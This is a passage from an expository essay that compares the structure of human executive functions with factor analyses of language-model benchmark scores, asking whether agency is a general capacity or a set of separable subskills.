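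If agents resembled people in this respect, goal persistence would be close to the general capacity itself rather than one component alongside state tracking and error recovery. An agent that lost hold of its goal would then do worse at everything else. For example, a support agent that had forgotten about the missing mobile data would have no reason to check the roaming setting or to notice that it had changed the wrong line. In people, the common factor also accounts for most of the links between executive functions and outcomes such as mental health and drug use. However, updating-specific ability is related to intelligence test scores even after allowing for the common factor. A similar result for an agent's subskill would justify testing that subskill separately.

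The comparison is imperfect, however, because an agent has to keep pursuing its goal through long tasks and setbacks as well as distraction. The Stroop task only requires a person to keep an instruction in mind for a moment while a word prompts a different response. A person could therefore do very well on it and still give up on a long task such as a tax return.

The finding that inhibition coincides with the common factor comes from later data, not from the 2000 study. If one common cause explains the correlations between that study's three latent variables, each correlation should be the product of two numbers, one for each variable, as in Spearman's theory. The values that fit are 0.92 for updating, 0.69 for inhibition and 0.61 for shifting, so updating would be closest to the common factor. In their review *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues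 (2018) note that Friedman and colleagues obtained the inhibition result in repeated analyses of one dataset. A few other groups have looked for a common factor and found a strong one.

### How well the structure holds up

Karr and colleagues gathered confirmatory factor analyses of 46 samples, covering 9,756 people. These analyses had reported anything from one factor to five. To find out which structure was most stable, they simulated 5,000 samples from 21 correlation tables in these studies and fitted seven competing models to the results. No model met their standards consistently. The nested model did best for adults, but it fitted adequately in only 41–42% of simulated samples and was clearly better than the others in 8–30%, depending on the criterion. For children and adolescents, a single factor did best, fitting adequately in 32–36%. Karr and colleagues suspected that journals had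 favoured models that happened to fit well in samples too small to give a stable answer.

This seriously weakens confidence in any exact structure, but it doesn't favour a single ability in adults, because the single-factor model did worse than the nested one in that group. If the difference between ages is real, executive functions begin as something close to one ability and separate as people grow up, so the answer to "one or many?" could change during development.

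Zanini, Miranda and colleagues (2021), in *An Adaptable, Open-Access Test Battery to Study the Fractionation of Executive-Functions*, suggest that the poor fits come from inconsistent choices of task. For example, some researchers had measured how much people can hold in memory and called it updating. Zanini and colleagues built a new set of six tasks, two for each function, that people answer aloud and at their own pace. They recovered the three correlated factors in 146 young people aged 9 to 15. But *Executive Functions and Emotional Granularity*, which used another six tasks and 153 people, reports that the three-factor model produced mathematically impossible values, while a single factor fitted well. Samples of about 150 people evidently can't settle which model is right. Rosales, Wong and Looney (2023), in *The Psychometric Structure of Executive Functions*, also doubt the three-factor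 model and prefer network models, which describe direct links between tasks without latent variables.

Inhibition is the weakest part of the structure. In *Bilingual advantages in executive functioning*, Paap and Sawi (2014) collected correlations between tasks that should all measure inhibition. Two common ones are the Simon task, in which people respond to a feature such as colour and ignore where on the screen it appears, and the flanker task, in which they respond to a central arrow and ignore its neighbours. In one study the two correlated at −0.01. In another, four versions of the Stroop task gave six correlations between −0.13 and 0.22, none statistically significant. A standard Stroop task and a version with numbers correlated at only 0.14 in 504 children. Updating tasks correlate more strongly, at 0.28 to 0.41 in the studies that reported them.

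Noise is the obvious excuse, but it doesn't explain the low correlations in the 2000 study. The highest correlation that two tests can be expected to show is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For keep track and letter memory, two poor measures, that limit is √(0.31 × 0.42) = 0.36. They correlated at 0.34, which is almost as high as they could. For antisaccade and stop-signal, two much better measures, the limit is √(0.77 × 0.92) = 0.84, and they correlated at 0.19. The updating tasks were noisy measures of nearly the same thing, while the inhibition tasks were fairly precise measures of mostly different things. (The reliabilities are themselves estimates, so the contrast matters more than the exact figures.)

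Noise may matter more in other samples. Conway and colleagues point out that psychologists designed classic attention tasks for experiments, not for comparing people. Experimenters want an effect that nearly everyone shows, but an effect that is nearly the same in everyone is little use for ranking people.

The nested model's missing inhibition factor may mean that inhibition is goal maintenance under another name, or that there is no general ability to inhibit, only a set of tasks with that label that have little in common. Paap and Sawi find it unsettling that inhibition seems to underlie the whole structure when no one can find a task that measures it well. In the 2000 study, the inhibition variable explained only about a fifth of the variation in a typical inhibition task. So even if goal maintenance is the common ability, a single test of resisting distraction measures it poorly, and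 the same would probably be true for agents.

Even the common factor could reflect several executive processes that most tasks draw on, as in process overlap theory, rather than one process that maintains goals.

### The possibility that it is only speed

Most executive tasks reward fast responses or show things only briefly. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed* proposes that the common factor reflects how quickly people take in information, not how well they maintain goals. If so, people who process everything faster would score higher on all nine tasks, and executive functions would appear unified because of a basic property of the nervous system that isn't specific to control.

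Researchers usually try to remove the effect of speed by subtraction. The Stroop score, for example, is the time taken to name the colour of a word that spells a different colour, minus the time taken to name the colour of a row of asterisks. Karhadkar and colleagues tested what remains after this subtraction in 797 twins, whom they assessed at 16 or 17 and again at about 29. They measured speed separately, with timed tests in which people matched strings of letters and numbers, did simple arithmetic and paired digits with symbols.

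The common executive factor correlated with speed at 0.68 in adolescence (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.75) and 0.67 in adulthood (0.59 to 0.75). Both intervals lie well below 1, so the common factor and this kind of speed are different variables. They still overlap a great deal, since a correlation of 0.68 means they share about 46% of their variance.

Changes over time also count against the idea that speed is fundamental. Faster adolescents had not gained more executive ability by age 29 than slower adolescents who started at the same executive level, although they should have if speed were fundamental. Adolescents with better common executive ability, however, had become somewhat faster than their earlier speed predicted. The effect was small (0.16 on a standardised scale, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.32).

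None of this fully answers the objection. Timed string matching and arithmetic also require people to keep a goal in mind, so the speed tests are as impure as the executive ones, and goal maintenance could explain some of the correlation. For the same reason, the speed tests may not measure the basic rate of taking in information that the objection is about. The safest conclusion is that speed is a large part of the common factor but probably not all of it.

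### Damage, drugs and brain activity

Brain injuries give more direct evidence than scores about whether these functions share a mechanism. The neuropsychologists Stuss and Alexander studied a large number of patients with injuries to different parts of the frontal lobes, using tasks that required them to pay attention, switch, tap rhythmically and respond quickly. According to Friedman and Robbins, different injuries went with different problems:

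- Damage high on the inner surface of the frontal lobes made patients slow to start and sustain a response, a function that Stuss and Alexander called energisation.
- Damage on the right side impaired monitoring, which is checking one's own performance and adjusting it.
- Damage on the left side impaired task setting, which is working out what a task requires and organising the steps.
- Damage low on the inner surface made it hard to keep to a task once it was under way, possibly because patients were easily distracted.

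This list resembles the proposed subskills of agency more than shifting, updating and inhibition do. Task setting is close to planning, and monitoring is close to the first step of error recovery. The list leaves out inhibition, which Stuss and Alexander thought emerged from other processes working together. But the findings conflict with the idea that maintaining goals is the common ability. If it were, damage that weakened goal maintenance should have impaired everything, and here keeping to a task looks like one problem among several. The match between regions and functions is rough, however, and Friedman and Robbins note that nobody has established how these functions relate to those of Miyake and colleagues.

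Animal experiments give cleaner double dissociations because researchers choose which part of the brain to damage. In marmosets, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, impaired learning that a previously rewarded object no longer brought a reward. Damage to a region further to the side impaired switching attention from one feature of objects to another, such as from colour to shape. Psychologists had considered both to be tests of mental flexibility, which many had treated as one ability, but the two tests depended on different regions. Task impurity is a problem here too, since an animal might fail the first test because it responds poorly to losing a reward, not because it is inflexible.

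Drugs produce similar patterns in people. Atomoxetine, which acts on the brain chemical noradrenaline, improved performance on the stop-signal task but did not affect learning from uncertain rewards. Citalopram, which acts on serotonin, affected this learning but not stopping. In marmosets, depleting dopamine in the front of the brain made the animals worse at remembering a location but better at switching attention between features. If both abilities depended on a single quantity, it would be hard to explain why the same change harmed one and improved the other. A brain state that holds information firmly may also make it harder to shift attention away from that information.

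Other findings from patients support a common ability. Duncan and colleagues studied people with head injuries and found low correlations between frontal lobe tests, but they also reported a common problem that they called goal neglect, in which a person disregards a task requirement they know about. This is not a failure of memory or understanding in the ordinary sense. An agent does something similar when it correctly lists a final speed test among its instructions and then closes the call without running one.

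Duncan also proposed that a set of frontal and parietal regions, the multiple-demand network, supports nearly every kind of goal-directed behaviour. (The parietal lobes are towards the top and back of the brain.) On this view, the same groups of neurons can represent whatever the current task requires, so no region in the network has a fixed speciality. The right inferior frontal gyrus, often said to specialise in stopping, shows why it is hard to decide between this view and one of specialised regions. The more damage patients had to it, the longer they took to stop a response, and damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes had no such effect, which suggests specialisation. But patients with damage to this gyrus also have trouble with spatial memory, as we would expect if it belongs to a network with many uses.

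Brain imaging shows some activity that executive functions share and some that is specific to particular functions. Friedman and Robbins cite a meta-analysis of 193 studies that found broadly the same frontal and parietal regions active in tasks of working memory, flexibility and inhibition, with some differences between types of task. A weakness of such comparisons is that the tasks differ in many ways besides the executive function involved. Saylik, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the unity and diversity of executive functions*, avoided much of this problem by building all their tasks from the same few numbers and colour words and changing mainly the instructions. The 29 participants did tasks for updating, inhibition, switching and dual-tasking (doing two things at once), along with simpler control tasks that made similar visual and motor demands. After subtracting activity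 in the control tasks, the researchers found frontal and parietal areas that were active for all four functions. They also found areas active only for updating, only for inhibition or only for dual-tasking, but none active only for switching.

Executive functions can share mechanisms even when people's scores on them are not correlated, and dual-tasking is a good example. Miyake and colleagues found no relation between people's dual-task scores and their shifting, updating or inhibition. Yet brain scans showed that dual-tasking relied partly on the same areas as the other functions. Friedman and Robbins describe a similar case, in which researchers looked for regions where the strength of activity predicted how well people did on three executive tasks. They found no significant overlap in these regions between the tasks, even though all three tasks activated some of the same regions on average.

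Evidence from patients also bears on a separate question from whether control has parts, which is whether it is distinct from other abilities. Some people with frontal damage make disastrous decisions in everyday life but have normal IQs and pass conventional tests of frontal function. Their damage is usually in regions involved in motivation and value, so they may lack appropriate concern for outcomes rather than the ability to control thought. Friedman and Robbins also conclude that the common executive factor overlaps with general intelligence but is not identical to it.

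### Twins and practice

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share half on average. If identical twins are much more alike on some trait than fraternal twins, genes probably explain much of the variation in it. Karhadkar and colleagues studied 213 identical and 182 fraternal pairs and estimated that genetic differences accounted for 98% of the variation in the common executive factor at age 17 and 89% at age 29. Those figures apply to the latent variable, which excludes noise and anything specific to one task. On the antisaccade task alone, identical twins' scores at age 17 correlated at only 0.53.

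The common factor could be this heritable without being a single biological process, because a gene can affect many processes at once, and thousands of genes with small, widespread effects would make separate processes vary together. Genetic influences on the common factor also correlated with those on speed, at 0.70 and 0.73, so many of the same genes may be involved in both.

The intermediate view requires specific differences that last, and in the twins they persisted over about twelve years. Between ages 17 and 29, the correlation was 0.96 for the updating-specific factor, 0.71 for the shifting-specific factor and 0.89 for the common factor. Updating-specific ability also correlated with speed, at 0.24 in adolescence and 0.42 in adulthood, while shifting-specific ability had no detectable relation to speed at either age. These results are hard to explain if the specific factors are just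 leftover noise.

Practice would be a more direct test. If executive functions rest on a common ability that exercise can strengthen, heavy practice at one of them should improve the rest. Bilingual people seem to get such practice in everyday life, because they must constantly choose one language and hold back the other. The psychologist Ellen Bialystok and many others have argued that this improves their control in tasks that don't involve language.

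The evidence for such a benefit is now weak. Paap and Sawi compared 58 bilingual and 62 monolingual students on 13 measures from four tasks and found very few differences, all favouring the monolinguals. A study of 504 children in Spain, half of them bilingual in Basque and Spanish, found no advantage on two Stroop-like tasks, and 180 bilingual children did no better than 180 matched monolinguals on a flanker task. Paap and Majoubi (2025), in *Voir La Vie Sans Rose-Colored Glasses*, report that recent meta-analyses mostly agree that the average advantage is very small and often disappears after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results.

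The psychologist John Grundy objects that significant advantages for bilinguals outnumber significant advantages for monolinguals, even in unpublished work, which shouldn't happen if publication bias were the whole explanation. Paap and Majoubi reply that researchers who expect an advantage can find one by choosing which measures to report or when to stop collecting data, and that students writing theses are under the same pressure to do so. Paap and Majoubi are parties to the dispute, having failed for years to find the benefit in their own laboratory. But the large null results don't depend on their explanation of the positive ones.

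Paap and Majoubi offer several reasons why practice doesn't improve performance on other tasks. One is that fluent bilinguals handle their languages automatically, with specialised mechanisms, and so hardly exercise general control. This seems plausible, and it would weaken the findings as evidence about the structure of executive function, because practice can't strengthen a common ability that it no longer uses. Their argument from heritability is less convincing. Heritability describes the causes of existing differences between people under existing conditions, and a new kind of training could raise everybody's ability without changing how heritable it is. Height is highly heritable, yet better nutrition has made whole populations taller.

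People also don't become bilingual at random. A stronger test would randomly assign volunteers to practise updating or to do an equally demanding activity that doesn't involve it, then compare the groups on new tests of updating, shifting and inhibition. The bilingual studies support the narrower conclusion that years of practice at one kind of control don't reliably produce better control in general.

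### What carries over to artificial agents

The most useful thing to borrow from Miyake and colleagues is their way of choosing tests. A recovery benchmark that used only failed database commands would measure knowledge of databases as well as recovery. An evaluator who followed their approach would also test recovery in a spreadsheet, a web browser and a program, and would vary the tests of planning and state tracking in the same way. The evaluator could then check whether the recovery tests correlate more strongly with each other than with the planning tests, and compare models with a single factor, several correlated factors and a nested structure.

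Evaluators can also use matched control tasks with agents. Just as Saylik and colleagues subtracted a simple version of each task, an evaluator can give an agent the same job with and without a fault and treat the drop in score as a measure of recovery. Subtraction lowers reliability because it removes what the two scores share but keeps the noise in both. If each score has the same reliability r and the two correlate at c, the reliability of the difference is (r − c) ÷ (1 − c). With a reliability of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.7, that is only 0.33.

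Reliability is easier to improve for agents than for people, because a test is new to a person only once, while an evaluator can erase an agent's record and run it again as often as the budget allows. If repeated runs raise the reliability of both scores to 0.95, the correlation between them rises to about 0.83 and the reliability of the difference to about 0.70. Repetition doesn't remove impurity, though, so a hundred runs of the database test would give a very precise measure of recovery and database knowledge combined.

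The statistics transfer much less well, because they assume independent test-takers. The 137 students were separate people, whereas many models are successive versions from one company, learned from the same text, or started as copies of another model. Twenty such models may provide no more information than five unrelated ones. There are also fewer models to test. The improvement in fit that let Miyake and colleagues reject a single factor grows roughly in proportion to the number of test-takers. With the same correlations but only 40 test-takers, it would have been about 4.6 instead of 15.9, well short of the 7.8 needed to reject a single factor. A study of 40 models could therefore miss a separation as large as the human one, even if all 40 were independent.

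The size of the human common factor doesn't apply to models either. Students at one university are fairly similar, while comparisons of models usually mix weak old models with strong new ones, which inflates the correlations. To reproduce the human comparison, an evaluator would need to compare models of about the same overall strength.

There is no reason to expect language models to have the same parts. Shifting, updating and inhibition are important in people because of particular human limits. People hold only a few items in mind at once, and practised readers can hardly help reading a word they see. A language model that takes the letter memory test has the whole list in its input and only needs to copy the last four letters. It has trouble tracking state in other tasks, such as working out from a long record of changes which phone line has roaming switched on.

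## The general factor in model scores

Researchers can study language models much as Miyake and colleagues studied students, because developers and independent testers publish scores for hundreds of models on many of the same benchmarks. Most of this research concerns model ability in general, so it bears mainly on whether agency is distinct from other abilities. If one factor accounted for nearly all the differences between models, a separate capacity for agency could explain little of them.

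### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales the columns so that all benchmarks have the same mean and spread, then calculates the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. Principal component analysis, a common method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, which is called the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variance, and so on.

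If K benchmarks all correlate with each other at r, the first component's share of the variance is

r + (1 − r) ÷ K.

When the correlations differ, putting their average in the formula gives the smallest possible share. At a correlation of 0.5, the share is 62.5% for four benchmarks but 50.5% for a hundred. A general factor therefore looks larger when there are fewer benchmarks, and percentages from sets of different sizes are not directly comparable. Factor analysis in the strict sense models only the variance that benchmarks share, so it usually gives lower figures than principal component analysis.

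The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. One rule is to keep every factor that explains more variance than a single benchmark does. Another, parallel analysis, is to keep the factors that explain more variance than the matching factors from random data of the same size. The two rules can give different numbers of factors for the same table.

Even when the number of factors is fixed, different sets of factors can imply the same correlations. Suppose a maths test and a reading test correlate at 0.48. In one description, both tests have a loading (correlation with a factor) of 0.8 on a general factor, and loadings of 0.4 and −0.4 on a second factor that contrasts maths with reading. The implied correlation is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.48. Another description has a maths factor and a reading factor. Each test loads 0.85 on its own factor and 0.28 on the other, which implies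 a correlation of 2 × 0.85 × 0.28 ≈ 0.48. A study that reports several factors has therefore not ruled out a general one.

### Early studies: three factors, then one

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models, most of them from the GPT-3 era, on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling, or predicting the next piece of text (31%), and reasoning (17%). The fit was poor with so few models, at 0.70 on an index where 0.95 is a usual standard, but a second statistical method sorted most tasks into similar groups.

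The tasks correlated at 0.56 on average, so by the formula above a single component would have captured at least 58% of the variance in the same table. Better evidence for separate abilities came from comparing models by how they had been trained. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions, tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on the language modelling factor (−0.50), and a single ability can't explain both results. However, the models differed in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that instruction tuning caused either difference.

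In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard, removed near-duplicates and analysed the remaining 591 models' scores on 12 tests. All the correlations between tests were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking cognitive tests. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with the usual 40–50% in people.

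Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge. That model produced impossible values, and they found only one narrower factor, which combined reading and knowledge. A model with only a general factor did not fit well either. The result is closer to the nested structure that psychologists found in human executive function than to a single ability.

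Scores correlate more strongly in models than in people partly because of the tests used. Nine of the 12 tests came from one exam, MMLU, and three composite scores for different fields of knowledge correlated at 0.98 or 0.99. The tests were also long and very reliable, which raises correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than in people.

### Newer and wider tables

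Correlations between benchmarks are still high. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared pairs of benchmarks by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two tests rank models. The median was 0.73. It was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as two maths tests (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68). Some of these correlations are very uncertain because Epoch required only five models in common to include a pair.

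This agreement is the basis for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each model a single number. The index uses an item response model with whole benchmarks in place of test items:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)).

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch AI estimates all these values together, choosing the ones that make the formula's predictions fit the known scores most closely. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks. It includes only models with results on at least four benchmarks, and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

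The median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90, though the lowest is 0.46. These correlations are partly circular because Epoch calculates the index from the same benchmarks. The formula also includes only one ability per model, so it would produce a single score even if models had several abilities. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its field.

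The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the related objection that what the index measures depends on the mix of tests. If evaluators add many difficult coding benchmarks, a model especially good at coding will rise on the index, partly because "general capability" now includes more coding.

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found more factors. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, they tested 60 models on 44 tasks and summarised the scores with eight factors, including understanding long documents, answering specialised questions and graduate-level reasoning. They call the table of scores "low-rank", meaning that a few factors reproduce most of it. The eight factors barely changed when they left out 30% of the models. Using six or seven factors made some of the eight merge or disappear, and using nine or ten added redundant ones.

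Some of these factors are less convincing than others. For example, no task has a loading above 0.38 on the one labelled "social and ethical judgment". Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors. Their result is also compatible with a large general factor, because factors can be rotated, as in the maths and reading example. But it does show that models with similar overall ratings can have different strengths.

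### Why the factor may be inflated

Krakauer found one of the largest general factors. Across 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, the first component explained 90% of the variance. However, the models came out over a period when scores on all five tests rose steeply.

Suppose older models average 40% on each of two tests and newer models average 60%. Within each generation, scores on the two tests are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 5 points. If half the models are old and half are new, the tests correlate at 0.8 across the whole group. The correlation comes entirely from the difference between generations, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between two new models.

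Krakauer also divided the models into periods and repeated the analysis within each, using four benchmarks:

| Period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

The last period begins with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer suggests that models then began to specialise, producing a second factor. The period has only four models, too few to establish this. The first component explains 64% of the variance in their scores, but random scores for four models on four tests would give about 60% on average, so the result is hardly evidence of any particular structure. When Krakauer analysed models from all the periods together, the first component still explained about 93%,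 which again suggests that mixing generations raises the figure.

Shared training text and ancestry may also inflate the factor. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates partly by comparing names and parameter counts (parameters are the numbers adjusted during training). Their results were similar with 2,415, 1,599 or 591 models, so near-copies probably didn't create the factor. But two models with quite different names can descend from the same original, and the filter would keep both.

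Developers add to the correlations by preparing for the same well-known tests. Epoch reports some evidence that developers who release their models' parameters optimise for benchmarks more aggressively. If some companies prepare more than others, the resulting differences in scores will look like differences in a general ability.

Missing scores are another problem. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. Researchers often fill such gaps with estimates based on the factors they have already found, so if they then analyse the completed table, they will find those factors again.

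Zeng and Papailiopoulos made two checks that avoid this circularity. They hid some known scores and found that two factors predicted them better than one factor or more than two. They also analysed blocks of the table with no missing scores, where the first component explained 90% of the variance for 42 models on four benchmarks and 78% for 11 models on seven. Filling in missing scores therefore didn't create the general factor, although these blocks are small and the analysis doesn't control for the models' ages.

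The choice of tests also affects how strongly scores correlate. When models get close to full marks on a benchmark, evaluators replace it with one that separates current models. They are more likely to trust a new test if the models they already consider strong do well on it, which favours tests that agree with the general ranking. Keeping an old test can instead lower correlations, because once all the scores are near the ceiling, the remaining differences are mostly noise. This may explain some of the decline in Krakauer's figures, since several of the four benchmarks were close to their ceilings by the last period.

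### Controlling for release date and model size

Krakauer tested the effect of age directly by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysing how far each model was above or below it. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77% on the five benchmarks and from 93% to 81% on the four. It was still high, so models that were above the line on one benchmark tended to be above the line on the others.

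This is the best evidence that the general factor is more than a trend over time, but it comes from 19 models in one analysis and 22 in the other. A straight line also can't fully describe progress that came in jumps. And date is an imperfect control, because companies release small, cheap models alongside large, expensive ones, and these differ on every test for reasons unrelated to their age.

Krakauer also looked for specialisation by removing the first component and correlating what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24. Krakauer takes this as a sign of competing groups of abilities beneath the general factor, but removing the component produces negative correlations anyway. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in that component, so each model's remaining scores add up to almost zero, and a high remaining score on one test must be offset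 by low ones on others. With five tests of equal variance, the average correlation would be −1 ÷ (5 − 1), or −0.25.

The pattern of the correlations that are left is more informative than their average. Competition mathematics stayed positively correlated with graduate-level science, and primary-school arithmetic with writing code. These correlations may reflect real differences between models, but they concern only the remaining 10% of the variance.

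Size is the other obvious explanation, since larger models tend to do better at most things. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor had a correlation of 0.54 with the number of parameters. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examined 4,395 models on 19 sets of questions and removed the part of each score that size could predict. The average correlation between the sets fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from roughly 62% to 49%.

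Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is largely a proxy for size and that controlling for size shows it to be illusory. The results don't support so strong a claim, because three-quarters of the average correlation remained after controlling for size, and size explained only 47% of the variation in the dominant factor.

In a further analysis, Kearns found three main factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance, in place of one dominant factor with 72%. This model included size, but it also stretched out differences between very low scores and between very high ones. When Kearns kept the stretching but left out size, the three main factors had almost the same shares (41%, 37% and 14%). The change of scale had therefore split up the dominant factor, and adding size made little difference.

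Size is only part of what makes a model strong, because two models with the same number of parameters may have been trained on very different amounts of text. No analysis here controls for age, size and shared ancestry together. The two that control for one of them suggest that a general factor remains but raw figures overstate it by between a tenth and a quarter.

### Why studies disagree on the number of factors

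The ADeLe Team, researchers who rate tasks by the abilities they require, give two reasons for the disagreement. One is that the population of models keeps changing. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it. If every model in a sample writes fluent English, fluency won't appear as a factor, however important it is. The same is true of an ability every model lacks. Burnell and colleagues' models still differed a great deal in predicting text, which helps explain why language modelling formed a factor of its own.

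The other reason is test coverage. A battery can't reveal an ability that none of its tests require, and one that consists mostly of maths and reasoning will tend to show a single factor. *Submodular Benchmark Selection (2026)* reports that two components explained 90% of the variance in the scores of 5,452 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, while it took eight to explain the same share for 118 models on 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards. Both the models and the tests differed, so coverage may not be the only cause, but a battery drawn from one exam can't settle how many abilities models have.

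Differences in method add to the disagreement. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities (2026)* reports that parallel analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Maimon and colleagues kept enough factors to explain 85% of the variance in their own table. The ten benchmarks would also have needed more than one factor to meet that target.

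The ADeLe Team also argues that models are too uneven to have only one to three underlying abilities. This goes too far, because a general factor that explains 77% of the variance leaves 23% for particular strengths and weaknesses. The team proposes instead to define 18 abilities in advance and rate how much of each a task requires. The ratings helped predict which new tasks a model would solve. However, the 18 abilities, like the five subskills of agency, may not vary independently.

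### How few of these tests involve agents

Almost none of the tests used by Burnell, Ilić and Gignac, Maimon or Kearns, or in Krakauer's main analyses, require a model to work in a loop as an agent does. The model has to produce an answer, a summary, a classification or a short program, which it can do well without ever having to notice that its own earlier action went wrong. A general factor in such scores, whether large or small, is therefore weak evidence about agency.

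One of Kearns's question sets comes close to testing a subskill of agency. Each question describes objects changing hands, and the model must work out where they end up, which requires state tracking but no action. In the analysis with three main factors, this set belonged mainly to the third, along with questions about the order of events, so state tracking might be partly separate from other kinds of reasoning. But that factor was strong mostly in the largest models, and difficult tests can form a group just because small models fail all of them.

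Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table is an exception because it includes many benchmarks of tool use and other agent tasks. All 133 benchmarks had positive loadings on the first component of the completed table, and 131 correlated positively with that component when they used only the known scores. Success at agent tasks therefore correlates with success at ordinary tests, at least among models that span several generations.

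*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index (2026)* uses a table in which every score comes from a model working in a harness. For eight models in the same harness, the first component explained 73.7% of the variance across 54 benchmarks. For 16 combinations of models and harnesses, it explained 67.1%, and a second component, which the paper attributes to the harness, explained 10.1%. The eight models ranged from weak to strong, which would raise the 73.7% figure. Both tables give only one score per benchmark, so a model that plans badly and a model that can't recover from mistakes may get the same scores.

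## Whether agent tasks form a dimension of their own

A general factor doesn't explain all the variation between models, and agency could explain some of the rest. If models at the same general level differ consistently on agent tasks, an analysis that includes enough of those tasks should find a second dimension. Two analyses of public benchmark scores have found something like this, though neither dimension is easy to interpret.

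### The second component in Epoch's data

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. For models with results at several reasoning settings, he used the best score on each benchmark. He filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five models with the most similar known scores.

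The first component captured about half the variance, and all its main weights were positive and of similar size. The second had positive weights on some benchmarks and negative weights on others. The largest were:

| Benchmark | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work at a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operates a desktop computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operates a desktop computer | 0.35 |
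| Factorio Learning Environment | Builds factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| VideoMME | Answers questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Predicts from a picture where a ball will land | −0.28 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solves research-level mathematics problems | −0.26 |

Burnham first interpreted the component as being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and perhaps mathematics. A colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

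This component is uncorrelated with the first one, so a high score means that a model is good at agent tasks relative to its overall level, not necessarily in absolute terms. GPT-5 had the lowest score, next to GPT-4o-mini, a far weaker model. Both were weaker on office and computer tasks than expected for their overall levels.

The second component may also be partly an artifact. It was only borderline significant in Burnham's parallel analysis, which compared it with random data. Filling in missing scores by averaging those of each model's nearest neighbours could have strengthened it, because a Claude model's nearest neighbours are probably other Claude models, and averaging their scores makes them look more alike. The component also doesn't cover agent tasks in general. SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software, and GSO, in which they make software run faster, both have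 substantial weights on the first component, but their weights on the second are not among the largest.

### Deep and contingent explanations

Burnham asks why one dimension captures so much of the variance, and describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do unrelated work to improve each one. The scores still rise together in that world because customers want models that can do many things, so developers do all of that work.

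The history of AI has examples of both narrow and general skill. AlphaGo played go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict the next word of largely unsorted web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

The deep world corresponds to Spearman's common cause, and the contingent world to a developer improving separate skills for the same release. Burnham accepts that benchmark scores look much the same in both. The second component is "a bit of evidence" for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI calls this evidence weak and gives more weight to developers' heavy spending on specialised training data. But that spending is also compatible with a deep world, since practice in one specialised environment might improve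 performance in many others.

Burnham proposes finding an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and checking whether its scores follow the general dimension. But outsiders don't know what models have trained on, so they can't be sure which benchmarks are unusual. Benchmarks on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the choice of benchmark.

The deep world as described is an extreme case. A large shared ability could exist alongside smaller ones that developers train separately, which is the intermediate view of agency applied to capability as a whole. If the second component is real, it is evidence against the extreme case but not against a large shared ability.

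### Four abilities instead of one

In 2026, researchers extended the Epoch Capabilities Index from one ability to four because a single scale could not fit both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on some abstract puzzles and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. On a single scale, the same test would have to be easier for both groups. The extended index includes groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as test-takers alongside the models.

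Each test-taker has four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a score g that guessing would achieve, and four positive weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it depends on each ability:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d).
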